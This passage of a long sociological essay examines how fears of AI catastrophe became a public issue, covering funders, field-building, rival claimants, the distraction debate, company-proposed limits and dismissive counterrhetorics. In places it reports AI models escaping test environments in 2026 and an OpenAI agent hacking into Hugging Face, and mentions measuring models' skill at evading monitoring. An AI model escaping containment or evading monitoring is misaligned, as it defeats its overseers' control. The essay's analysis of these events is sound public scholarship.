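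*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes one such reader, Holden Karnofsky. He was a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He admitted that he knew little about AI, and saw that few of the people who ought to know more had endorsed the group.

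By 2015 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and the foundation made AI risk a priority. Karnofsky credited Bostrom's book and that year's open letter with changing his mind. In 2011 the lack of expert support had counted against MIRI, but Karnofsky had since concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

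Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a much wider audience. The title states the whole claim. To explain how training could give a machine aims that nobody chose, they compare it with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar that later led them to invent calorie-free sweeteners. The middle of the book is a story about an imaginary AI that escapes and wipes out humanity. They propose an international treaty so strict that nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

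The book reached the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks. It was part of a plan that MIRI, where Soares is president, adopted in 2024 to put policy and communications ahead of research. It is harder to tell how many people the book persuaded, because many buyers probably agreed with it already, given its title. Bostrom's influence on Open Philanthropy is easier to trace, because Karnofsky explained his decision in writing.

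### Where the money came from

According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023. This included $14 million for MIRI and $30 million for OpenAI, which was then a non-profit.

The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also began Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations.

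Some funders of work on other AI issues are much smaller. The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals that year, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). Richer foundations also fund such work, however, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. In October 2025, ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, promised $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI.

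Much of the money for AI safety depends on the success of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two companies selling shares to the public. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Employees of AI companies also donate. Chen asked others in the field how likely it was that the leading companies would lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. One person cited an estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

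The movement wants AI to slow down, but a slowdown could reduce the fortunes that pay for its campaign. One of Chen's respondents thought the loss might not matter, because the money would be less useful if AI stalled.

### Universities, campaigners and governments

In the early years, universities gave the claim a respectability it would not have had on a mailing list. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and Cambridge's centre for existential risk followed in 2012. But in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped Bostrom's institute from hiring or raising money, and in April 2024, a year after the issue had become front-page news, the university closed it.

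By then the field no longer depended on Oxford. Independent non-profits did much of the research, and some did work that governments might otherwise have done. Redwood Research, for example, investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Stan reports that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

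Campaign groups differ widely in wealth. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which organised most of the open letters, tokens worth about $665 million at the time. PauseAI, which holds street protests, has far less money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community for "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition". Donors who favour research and quiet advice to officials may have contributed to this, since neither requires a large membership.

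Donors have also started paying for news coverage. In early October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement was funding reporting on AI. The money probably did not cause the surge in coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, since that surge came weeks before the report. It could influence which AI stories reporters have time to pursue in quieter months.

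Governments were the last to sponsor the claim. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, far more than any university institute had. Bareis and colleagues note that the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio in 2024 to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such a position gives a claims-maker a role in the official response to the claim. It also makes the problem harder to drop, because officials now have deadlines to meet whether or not newspapers are interested.

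### How the field reproduces itself

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the people behind the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. They first looked at who was receiving grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up that year.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how four kinds of activity held together an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The four were career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

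They found that recruiting people and producing ideas support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Because members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community is represented in most places where people discuss AI.

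Ahmed says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an Overthink podcast interview, that recruits mostly came from computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They often published on forums without peer review, so they could build on each other's work very quickly. The community had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, whose figures went to journalists and politicians. Other movements have used such institutions in the same way for decades, and Ahmed doesn't call the community's use of them a distortion of how they work.

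*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a warning about "monoculture" from the study. If everyone reads the same books and trusts the same people, they may all make the same mistake. It proposes making researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their work. The worry seems reasonable, but Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. Climate scientists and AI ethicists also have prizes, favourite books and friends who hire each other. Without a comparison, the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

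Ahmed also openly criticises the field and calls some of its claims hype. She would like its leading figures to say what society stands to lose if they are wrong. But the study's description, much of which would be familiar to people who work in AI safety, doesn't depend on this opinion.

### Has AI had its ozone hole?

Hannigan's favourite example of a powerful image is the ozone hole. Ozone loss worried few people until scientists could show it as a hole over Antarctica, although the "hole" is a region where the ozone is much thinner.

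The sociologist Sheldon Ungar took this further in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), which asks why the public understood something about ozone but very little about climate change. Ungar assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. They still learned about the ozone hole because it had two advantages that climate change lacked. It fitted metaphors they already knew from popular culture, since anyone who had watched *Star Trek* could picture harmful rays coming through a damaged shield. It was also what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", an immediate and concrete risk in everyday life, because people could get skin cancer from lying in the sun.

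The image of the ozone hole was so memorable that people wrongly used it to explain climate change. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes how widely people came to believe that the ozone hole causes climate change.

Claims about AI catastrophe have always had metaphors to draw on. Films have taught people what it means for a machine to go rogue, though they have also led people to expect machines that look menacing and want revenge. The claims have lacked a hot crisis. ChatGPT brought AI into everyday life, but most users found it helpful.

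The nearest equivalents to the ozone hole so far are the models' escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. But the ozone hole was the damage scientists had warned about, and they could measure it again each year when it returned. The escapes were only one step towards catastrophe, and they didn't harm the people who read about them. That may be partly why Quinnipiac found so little change in how Americans expected AI to affect their daily lives.

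An AI equivalent of the ozone hole would probably be an accident that injured many people and that investigators could trace to a model acting against its operators' wishes. A terrorist attack using AI would be just as frightening but would point to a different danger. Such an event isn't strictly necessary, since climate change later became a major public issue without anything as simple as the ozone hole, though it took much longer.

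### What the conditions leave out

Hannigan calls his six conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a problem could meet them all and still fail. He drew them mainly from successful cases, but Betts (1997), reviewing the book's first edition, notes that one of its three case studies, bovine growth hormone, never became a fully fledged environmental problem. Hannigan blamed this partly on campaigners' inability to connect the hormone with social justice, which isn't one of his six conditions. As with the open letters, a fair test of the conditions would have to include the forgotten cases.

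Media attention is also an odd condition for a problem's success, because it is part of that success. Saying that AI catastrophe became a public issue in 2023 because the media covered it explains very little. If it became a public issue that year without meeting the economic condition, that condition can't be necessary, at least for getting attention. Hannigan could reply that attention isn't the same as success, and that none of the binding laws campaigners wanted most had passed.

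Institutional sponsorship explains more, but mainly how widely the claim spread. Grants pay for researchers' time, conferences and polls, which can bring an argument to a student or a senator who would otherwise never have heard it. Grants don't explain why that person finds it convincing. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and much of the community's work was voluntary. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would have lost his funding if he had worked on AI safety. People who take safety grants often believed in the danger first, which is why they applied.

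The timing also suggests that funding alone does not explain the rise in public interest. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved, so the field lost one of its biggest donors just before public interest reached its first major peak. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which probably raised that interest more than any grant did.

Earlier that year Bankman-Fried had funded more than $10 million of campaign spending for Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon on pandemic prevention. The advertisements were hard for Democratic primary voters to avoid, but Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner.

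## Which AI harms count, and who speaks for the problem?

Grants and institutes helped people who feared AI catastrophe get a hearing, but many others were warning about biased software or AI's effects on jobs, children or electricity bills. These groups disagreed about which harms deserved laws and money, and whose advice politicians should take.

### Owning a problem

The American sociologist Joseph Gusfield used "ownership" to mean the recognised authority to define a problem and say what should be done about it. His example in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) was drink-driving. American officials and researchers mostly blamed the driver for drink-driving deaths, though they could also have blamed flimsy cars, badly lit roads, or towns where nobody could get home from a bar without driving. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a review of Gusfield's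 book, describes the result as a "drama of individualism" about the "killer drunk". Blaming the driver made arrests and licence bans the obvious remedies, rather than safer cars or late buses.

Gusfield also distinguished causal responsibility from political responsibility. The drunk driver causes the crash, but people expect the police and the courts to prevent the next one. Whoever owns a problem strongly influences what people blame for it and whom they expect to solve it.

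Both questions are unsettled for AI. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the fault could lie with the bank, the developer or the records the software learned from. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified four main difficulties in making sense of AI, including assigning responsibility for its effects on society.

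### The contenders

At least seven groups have claimed some authority over the problem. The table simplifies their positions, since people within each group disagree.

| Group | Main harms | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers | Discrimination, surveillance, exploited workers | Companies and employers using flawed systems in an unequal society | Regulate existing products and hold their makers accountable |
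| AI safety researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Systems whose goals nobody can reliably set, and a race to build them | Research, testing, and slowing or stopping development |
| AI companies | Misuse and loss of control, but also missing AI's benefits | Progress that outruns safeguards, and careless rivals | Companies' own safeguards and shared standards |
| Security agencies | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Testing for dangerous capabilities, and controls on access |
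| Trade unions | Lost jobs, lower pay, monitoring at work | Employers cutting costs | Bargaining rights and limits on replacing workers |
| Child-safety campaigners | Self-harm, sexual exploitation, dependence on chatbots | Products designed to keep children using them | Age limits, design rules and lawsuits |
| Opponents of data centres | Higher electricity bills, loss of water and land | Rapid building for AI companies | Refusing permits or making companies pay the costs |

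The ethics researchers' case is clearest in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2024 Scientific American article by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They blame the people who sell and use these systems, and want policy to rest on peer-reviewed research instead of companies' own publications. They also compare language models to a Magic 8 Ball and deny that the models can reason. That comparison is hard to defend now that models make mathematical discoveries, but a wrongful arrest does the same harm whether or not the software can reason.

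In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn against treating ethics and safety researchers as two opposing camps. They think the real differences are about how likely AI is to escape control, and whether to prioritize the greatest number of people or those who are already worst off. Both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues also object to calling bias a "short-term" problem when it may last for decades, and to reserving the word "safety" for extinction risks, which implies that a wrongly arrested person was safe.

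Unlike both groups of researchers, child-safety campaigners can point to victims with names and photographs. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Opponents of data centres can point to a building, and their cause can also serve people with other fears, because a company can't train larger models without somewhere to put the chips. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on building data centres, nine months before he unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence.

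### The charge of distraction

Many people who study present harms say that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that made this charge: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee's immediate issues were cyber-attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. That list is closer to a security agency's than to Hanna and Bender's, so people who agree that talk of extinction is a distraction may still disagree about which harms it distracts from.

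The quarrel became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In that 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major argued that language models string together plausible words without understanding them, and warned about bias and environmental costs. They did not want their work used to support the letter. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

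The four also published a joint reply, arguing that the harm comes from the choices of people and companies, not from machines with powerful minds. They said companies should have to document their training data and make clear when text or images are synthetic. A pause on training larger models would do nothing about the systems already in use.

The pause letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, however, and it asked for ways to mark synthetic content and for liability when AI causes harm. Its demands and the reply's overlapped more than their tone suggests. The two sides disagreed more about the reasons for those demands, and about whether people who feared superintelligence should be the ones making the case.

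### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took this criticism much further in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many followers of these movements hope that technology will free people from the limits of their bodies and let their descendants spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace these hopes to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist.

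They argue that this outlook leads some people to build artificial general intelligence and others to fear it, and that both groups neglect the people AI already harms. They would prefer engineers to build systems that have a defined purpose and that others can test.

The connection with futurist movements is real. Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the paperclip machine on the Extropians' mailing list, and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. The connection with eugenics is much looser. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics reply that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together. An effective altruist who gives money for malaria nets, for example, may have no interest in settling space. The critics also reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe.

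The acronym also explains less as more people join the cause. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what recent models could do, and the evangelical leaders who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence are unlikely to be transhumanists. Gebru and Torres are more convincing about who should own the problem, because everyone else has reason to want a say when a small group with unusual hopes for the future defines what would be good for humanity.

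### Do readers get distracted?

Researchers can test, at least on readers, whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from the first half of 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

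Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the May and June experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings.

| Rating | February or May experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
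| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, other ratings should have fallen. Only one did, the impact of present harms in the May experiment, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment was larger and found no such effect. Its participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

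The title is still a little too confident, since Hoes and Gilardi reported only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced for politics and gender but not a random sample of the public. They saw five headlines in one sitting, whereas a newspaper reader in September 2026 saw such headlines for weeks.

Participants also didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. They could give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose which hearing to attend. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, overlooks this difference when it concludes from the study that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,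 saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Do legislators?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, focusing on institutions. In their version, it does so through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether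 it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also accept that executives are prominent, but point out that executives dominated debates about tobacco and energy too, and played down the dangers. They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, since companies also respond to present embarrassments. In 2024, Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes.

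They answer the further premise by arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. A law requiring companies to test their models could help with both bias and loss of control. They concede that some trade-offs exist, since removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported".

This is a fair verdict on the claim that talk of extinction causes all four effects, but much of the evidence is thin. The California example concerns one governor, and the legislature had spent time on SB 1047 and passed it before Newsom vetoed it. An argument can also lack support because nobody has collected the data. Risto Uuk, who wrote the paper with six others, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers who discount what companies say about themselves should be equally cautious here,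 though his employer doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a language model sorted the negative effects of AI mentioned in news articles, and existential risk made up about 3.5 percent of them. That share is too small to have crowded the other harms out of the news, at least before the surge of 2026. Existential risk could still crowd them out of a committee's agenda, which has room for far fewer topics.

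The British AI institute's change of remit in 2025 shows how hard it is to tell why a harm drops off an official agenda. The institute dropped bias and kept loss of control, which looks like the displacement the critics feared, but the government's stated reasons had nothing to do with extinction. A direct test would compare hours of hearings, regulators' staff time and research grants for each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023. It would also have to estimate what officials would have done if they had spent less time on extinction, since they might have turned to tax policy instead of bias.

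### Keeping humans in charge

Campaigners can also try to stop competing by putting their concerns under one name. One way to do this is domain expansion, the sociologists' term for stretching an accepted problem to cover further conditions. Joel Best's standard example is child abuse. In the early 1960s American doctors drew attention to the "battered child", typically a toddler with unexplained fractures. Campaigners later extended the category to neglect, emotional cruelty and sexual abuse. Best (2015) explains in *Beyond Case Studies* that this is easier than starting again because once people agree that child abuse is bad, a campaigner only has to persuade them that something else harms children too. Opponents can reply that the first claim was a way to get later ones accepted.

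*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) describes itself as a declaration "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". More than 40 organisations endorsed it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both endorsed it.

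The phrase "keeping humans in charge" can cover the concerns of different groups. A safety researcher may read it as a demand for machines that people can switch off, an actor as protection against a digital replacement, and a parent as a limit on what a chatbot says to a child. "Loss of control" was once a technical term for the escape of a superintelligent system, but its meaning expands to include losing control of one's job or family life.

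The expansion also works in the other direction, which may matter more. Unions and parents' groups were campaigning about jobs and children long before most people had heard of superintelligence. By joining them, the safety groups linked an unfamiliar danger to worries that voters already had. They also gained members and local branches, which a movement of researchers and donors had mostly lacked.

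An endorsement doesn't show which danger an organisation cares about, and neither did a signature on the pause letter. The coalition may stay united while it is opposing the companies, but struggle to agree when a bill can include only some of its demands. A teachers' union, for example, could be satisfied with classroom rules that do nothing about the race to superintelligence.

### The companies' bid

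Gusfield noticed that some groups try to disown a problem, since its owner may have to pay for the solution. AI companies have mostly done the opposite with catastrophe, saying that their products could become uncontrollable and that they themselves are the right people to work out the limits.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, based on a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity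 until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the wider argument in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how much more capable than people AI may become, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers cross each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", but didn't explain why. The limits are flexible,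 since OpenAI would let them loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the objections. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage at which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

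Kaplan also thought that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit only on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

The objections are good, and Kaplan supported the first with figures. But every measure he and Pachocki discuss concerns what a model can do. A company could stay within all these limits, and the police could still use its software to arrest the wrong person.

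Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws that would give outsiders a larger role. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the proposals include outside testing and auditing, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and evaluators inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. The companies would still build the systems, but others could also tell whether anyone had broken the limits.

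## How are the claims dismissed?

Jakub Pachocki, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei disagree about how to limit AI, but all three think it could become dangerous enough to need limits. In September and October 2026, many politicians and columnists replied that it couldn't, or that nobody needed to do anything new about it. Sociologists call standard replies like these counterrhetorics. People use the same few to block claims, or their proposed remedies, on otherwise unrelated issues.

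### Nine counterrhetorics

John Kitsuse, who co-wrote *Constructing Social Problems*, listed nine counterrhetorics with Peter Ibarra in 1993. People who use the five "sympathetic" ones accept the problem, at least in part, but resist the remedy. People who use the four "unsympathetic" ones reject the problem as well. The definitions below follow *Counter-rhetorics and sympathetic strategies…* (2015), a blog post that quotes a summary from a thesis by R. Tabler. In the hypothetical examples, parents ask a town council for speed bumps outside a school.

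| Type | Group | Meaning | Reply to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalising | Sympathetic | The problem is inevitable | "People will always speed." |
| Costs involved | Sympathetic | The remedy would cost more than it is worth | "Speed bumps would delay ambulances." |
| Declaring impotence | Sympathetic | We would like to help but lack the means | "There's no money left this year." |
| Perspectivising | Sympathetic | The claim is only the speaker's opinion | "That's how you see it." |
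| Tactical criticism | Sympathetic | The claim is fair but the methods are wrong | "You shouldn't have blocked the road." |
| Antipatterning | Unsympathetic | These are isolated incidents | "Two accidents aren't a trend." |
| Telling anecdote | Unsympathetic | One case shows that the claim isn't generally true | "My son walks there every day and he's fine." |
| Insincerity | Unsympathetic | The speaker has a hidden agenda | "You just want your house to be worth more." |
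| Hysteria | Unsympathetic | The speaker is emotional or irrational | "You're overanxious." |

Perspectivising is an odd fit for the sympathetic group, since someone who calls a claim "just your opinion" concedes very little. The division is still useful because the two groups need different answers. If the council is worried about ambulances, the parents need to show that ambulances could still get through, which more accident figures won't do.

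### Panic, hoax and China

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who attributed Jacob Coxon's warning to fear of change, also said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. This is a charge of hysteria, because it describes the state of mind of the people who are worried. But in the same speech he allowed that there might be something to deal with. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports him saying that the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government could reduce the potential harms.

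Two columnists compared the alarm with Covid. One of them, Josh Hammer, asked in The Patriot Post's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) what AI doomsaying was "if not a form of digital COVID". He likened lockdowns and mask mandates to the Salem witch trials, and called the alarm over AI a "baseless moral panic". The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that term famous in 1972 with a study of how the British reacted to fights between two groups of teenagers, the mods and the rockers. A panic is fear out of proportion to the danger, so anyone who uses the term needs some idea of how large the danger is.

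Hammer's evidence was that opinion had changed very fast. He compared the Politico poll of September 2026, in which 63 percent thought AI might destroy humanity, with a December 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly split. But the December poll asked about data centres, and a majority had already told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

The other Covid comparison is in the headline of Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, though the article's argument has little to do with panic. Michael Lind thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI, and that governments should regulate its uses in medicine, defence and so on separately, because "there is no 'one' AI". He notes that Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, also pointed out that companies can already be prosecuted for dangerous products.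 Someone who fears extinction could reply that prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done.

Donald Trump's response to the extinction fears changed within days. He had no concerns about extinction, according to a report on 11 September (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). By 15 September he was calling the fears a "hoax", a word he had long used about climate change, and attacking Amodei for wanting to slow down (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). He also named himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Calling the fears a hoax accuses the people who raise them of insincerity. But on 19 September, in a post that Lind quotes, Trump promised to cherish the industry while "looking for BAD", which he thought the existing courts could handle.

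Trump also said that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million to spend, had since the previous year been defending the growth of AI as critical to countering China, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). People often shorten this argument to "China will build it anyway", which combines two replies. The claim that China would build superintelligence whatever Americans did is a naturalising reply, because it presents the danger as inevitable. The claim that America would lose power by stopping is a reply about costs.

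Neither version addresses Coxon's fear, because a machine that nobody can control would be just as dangerous if Americans built it. The argument is more persuasive to someone who thinks the danger is small, or that American companies would handle it better. Anthropic employees who accept the danger but keep working because they fear a less careful rival are a clearer example of sympathetic counterrhetoric than anyone at the Pentagon.

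### Philip Ball's two essays

The British science writer Philip Ball is harder to classify. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. He objects that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent seems "plucked out of thin air", and that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he could only point to the OpenAI model that had hacked its way into the Hugging Face website. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames that incident on the company, whose engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This argument is antipatterning, since it treats the escape as a security lapse and not as a sign of things to come. However, people who fear AI catastrophe also expect companies to make mistakes like this.

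The essay's subheading adds that most predictions by people who work in AI "have been wrong". A critic who mentions only Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists is using a telling anecdote. A full record of someone's forecasts would be real evidence of their reliability, but sceptics' forecasts would have to be checked in the same way. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that "our community" had beaten back the argument about extinction, but six months later that argument was front-page news.

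In October, Ball called extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and said that the real counter-argument concerned the framing, not the probabilities. His argument is closest to perspectivising. He also quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", which uses the sociological term "constructed" as a criticism.

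Other writers thought that somebody had organised the alarm. The table classifies their replies with the rest.

| Source of the reply | Words | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | "doom loop" | Hysteria |
| Hammer | "a form of digital COVID" | Hysteria |
| Lind's headline | "the new Covid panic" | Hysteria |
| Lind's argument | existing laws "are adequate" | None |
| Trump | "hoax" | Insincerity |
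| The Daily Wire, a conservative news site | "This was an op" | Insincerity |
| Issues & Insights, an opinion site | "can't be organic" | Insincerity |
| Leading the Future, as Weigel describes it | "critical to countering China" | Costs involved |
| Mitchell | no "proper security measures in place" | Antipatterning |
| Ball on forecasts | "most of their predictions have been wrong" | None, or telling anecdote |
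| Ball on the industry | "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" | Perspectivising |

The complaint that Coxon had frightened everyone without telling them what to do would count as tactical criticism. The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is an argument about costs, because it objects to the public attention such talk takes up.

### Replies that fit no type

Some people think the argument for the danger is wrong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026).

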